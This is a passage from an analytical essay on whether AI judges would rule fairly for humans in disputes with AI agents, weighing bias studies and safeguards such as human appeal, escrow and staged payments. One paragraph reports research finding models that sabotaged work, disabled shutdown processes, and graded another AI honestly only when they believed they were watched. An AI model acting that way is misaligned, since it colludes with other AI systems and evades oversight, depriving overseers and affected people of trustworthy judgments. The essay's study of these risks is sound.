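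The effect would probably be smaller in a dispute. The two texts in each pair described the same product, so the models had little but style to judge by, whereas a judge also has evidence and a contract. All five models are also old. But Yu describes a more worrying result with a GPT-4 evaluator, which ranked a persuasively written response highly even though it had no real content.

If the judge is biased toward AI prose, the programmer can protect herself by having a model write her submissions. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of doing this a "gate tax" on people who deal with AI decision-makers. For a $100,000 claim, the tax would be trivial. Using a model would remove the difference between human and AI prose, but a stronger advocate would still have an advantage over a weaker one.

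### Whether models favour their own developer's systems

The human would worry more if the agent's developer had also built the judge. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the counts from the same experiment to test whether models favoured their own writing over other models' writing. On products, models chose their own text over the human text 78.8% of the time, and another model's text over the human text 77.5% of the time. Across all three types of text, models favoured their own writing by 1.9 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both from OpenAI, showed no extra preference for each other's texts.

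The experiment would probably have detected a preference of 3.4 points or more, but it can't rule out a smaller one. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and that the answer matters to its business. His figures come from public data, so others can check them.

The studies he reviews have conflicting results. One tested 20 judges on answers of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own answers and nine were biased against them. Another concluded that only about half of the reported cases of self-preference survive a stricter statistical test. Two studies looked for favouritism between related models and found it, at 3.4 to 8.4 points in one and 6.6 and 11.5 points in the other. A bias of 11.5 points would matter a great deal to a programmer whose opponent was a model closely related to the judge.

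A newer test, *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), found that no judge significantly favoured its own developer's models. It used two Claude models to label messages in exchanges with AI agents, then had judges from other companies label 184 of the messages. But 184 disputes in which each side should have an even chance of winning would reliably reveal only a bias of about ten percentage points or more, so a similar result could miss a smaller bias.

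Differences in strictness may be easier to find than favouritism. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* compared models with human raters on answers about global health. The odds that GPT-5 would rate an answer more highly than people did were 0.33, compared with 5.81 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.88 for Claude, which came closest to the human raters. A strict judge could hurt or help the programmer, depending on which side had the burden of proof, as in the Lemon disputes.

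These measurements mostly concern leanings. The closest evidence of disloyalty is *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, which reports that all the models it evaluated acted to protect another model, for example by deliberately introducing errors or disabling shutdown processes. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) adds that some models pretended to grade another AI accurately when they thought people were monitoring them, and manipulated its scores when they thought nobody was. Such behaviour would defeat an audit of the programmer's judge. However, those models were protecting another AI from shutdown, which is considerably different from helping an AI agent keep $100,000, and no experiment has shown a judge doing that.

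### Whether AIs would keep courts fair for people

Even if some AI judges were disloyal, AI agents might have their own reasons to demand fair ones. Kolt expects agents to use contracts and courts to pursue their goals, and later to help write and enforce the law. He discusses a proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein to give AI agents rights under private law, such as contract and property law. They argue that this would encourage trade that benefits both sides and make people safer.

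The economist Robin Hanson has argued that AIs would need law to keep the peace among themselves, and that they would hesitate to rob humans if doing so weakened the law that protected their own property. On this view, the programmer needs the agents to use the same court she does, whether or not they care about her.

Suppose other agents learn of the ruling against the programmer. If the judge sided with the agent for no apparent reason, they would have to worry that it might rule against them next time, and some would move to another judge. But if the judge is unfair only to people, the ruling gives other agents no reason to worry about their own cases, and they can keep using it. The threat of losing users therefore protects the programmer well against an unpredictable judge but poorly against one that discriminates against people.

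Human courts have discriminated in this way. In the Dred Scott case of 1857, the US Supreme Court held that Black Americans weren't citizens and so couldn't sue in federal court, while white merchants went on using those courts to enforce their contracts. The courts didn't protect everybody, even though powerful people needed them. Hanson's argument would be stronger if humans and AIs owned and lent to so many of the same businesses that a judge couldn't rob one group without harming the other.

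Jan Kulveit, who also worked on the product experiment, takes the opposite view with his co-authors in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on human work, and may serve them less once AI does that work. They warn, in a passage Kolt quotes, that the legal system could become "incomprehensible to humans". Kolt calls this danger legal disempowerment. He also warns that giving AI agents broad legal rights could backfire, since corporations have used their legal status to shape the law in their favour.

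The drift could happen without a hostile AI. Suppose people bring half of the judge's cases this year but only one in 200 a decade from now. The operator first stops translating rulings into plain language, because agents don't need it. Then it shortens the appeal period from two weeks to ten minutes, because almost every user can respond within a minute. Each change makes sense for nearly all of its customers. After both changes, the programmer still has the same formal rights as an agent but can't use any of them.

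eBay's history fits this view, as the platform had a commercial reason to settle buyers' complaints because it wanted them to come back. But dependence isn't the only thing that keeps institutions fair. Courts protect children and people with severe disabilities, who have little economic power, because other people care about them and the law reflects this. Governments could also require a human appeal even if no operator found it profitable. The drift argument is therefore only convincing if people lose political control along with their economic importance, and it doesn't establish how quickly either would happen.

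The drift argument seems stronger for a private service built for AI agents, which can lose all its human customers and still make money. Hanson's argument has more force for state courts, as long as people and AI agents depend on the same judgments and people still control the state. To see which way things are going, observers could track how many people bring cases, how often they appeal in time, and whether those who lose can explain why they lost.

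### What could still protect the programmer

The programmer may never learn whether the judge is loyal, so the most useful protections work without this knowledge. The most obvious is a human appeal before payment, in which the $100,000 stays in escrow until a named person with no tie to the agent, the developer or the operator has looked at the case.

This person could review the ruling without mastering all 300 pages. She could read the email about the change in the fourth month, check whether the judge dealt with it, and ask an engineer to run the booking system. The appeal would catch many plain errors. It would be less likely to catch a disloyal judge that had based its ruling on a technical point she couldn't follow, and it would be useless if she approved whatever the judge had drafted.

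Two AI systems could argue the technical point in front of her, each pointing out the other's mistakes. The result stated in the title of Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) favours this arrangement. If it holds for contract disputes, a person would be a better choice for the appeal than a small, cheap model. The programmer would still need an AI advocate about as good as the agent's, or the outcome would depend mostly on the difference in skill between the two advocates.

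The contract also has to settle what happens if the human reviewer can't understand the ruling. If the money stays in escrow, the agent can wait for years while the programmer has rent to pay. If the judge's ruling stands, a disloyal judge has a reason to be obscure. A better rule would release the money to the programmer unless the judge can explain the agent's case in terms the reviewer can check. This would sometimes cost an honest agent money, but the agent is much better placed than the programmer to produce a clear explanation.

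Limiting the sum at stake in each dispute also helps. Suppose the contract divides the work into 20 stages of $5,000, and the agent puts the money for each stage into escrow before she begins it. If the judge cheats her once, she can stop, having lost $5,000 instead of $100,000. The bond required at a 5% chance of detection falls from $1.9 million to $95,000. Smaller disputes also make counting more useful, because a judge that wants to steal $100,000 has to cheat in 20 cases instead of one. But the limit must apply to the whole project, because a judge that could rule on all 20 stages at once could still take everything.

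Staged payments have drawbacks for both sides. Some work can't be divided neatly, and half a booking system may be worth nothing to the agent. But staged payments require no knowledge of the judge, and a person without a lawyer can understand them.

A delay before payment helps only if someone uses the time to look for mistakes or corruption. If a two-week delay raised the chance of catching a corrupt ruling from 5% to 20%, the necessary bond would fall from $1.9 million to $400,000. At 5% interest, holding $100,000 for two weeks would cost a party that had won fairly only about $190. If the programmer won, she might find the wait harder than the agent would, so the escrow could pay her a small part at once and hold the rest.

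The right to leave could mean refusing the AI judge before signing the contract, or taking the dispute to a human court afterwards. Lemon's customers had the second option, because a ruling by Kleros's jurors bound the company but not them. A similar clause would bind the AI agent to the ruling but let the programmer reject it. The escrow would have to hold the money while the court decided, and the contract would have to name a person or company she could sue, since an AI agent has no legal personality.

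Refusing the judge beforehand helps her only if she has other customers. If most of the buyers for her work are AI agents and they all insist on the same judge, she can avoid it only by giving up most of her income. Programmers who refused together would have more influence, but they would first need evidence that the judge was unfair. That would take 780 comparable rulings, far more than any of them will ever see. A duty to publish results, which would have helped Lemon's customers, would help programmers too if it also covered the size of each claim and whether each party was a person or an AI.
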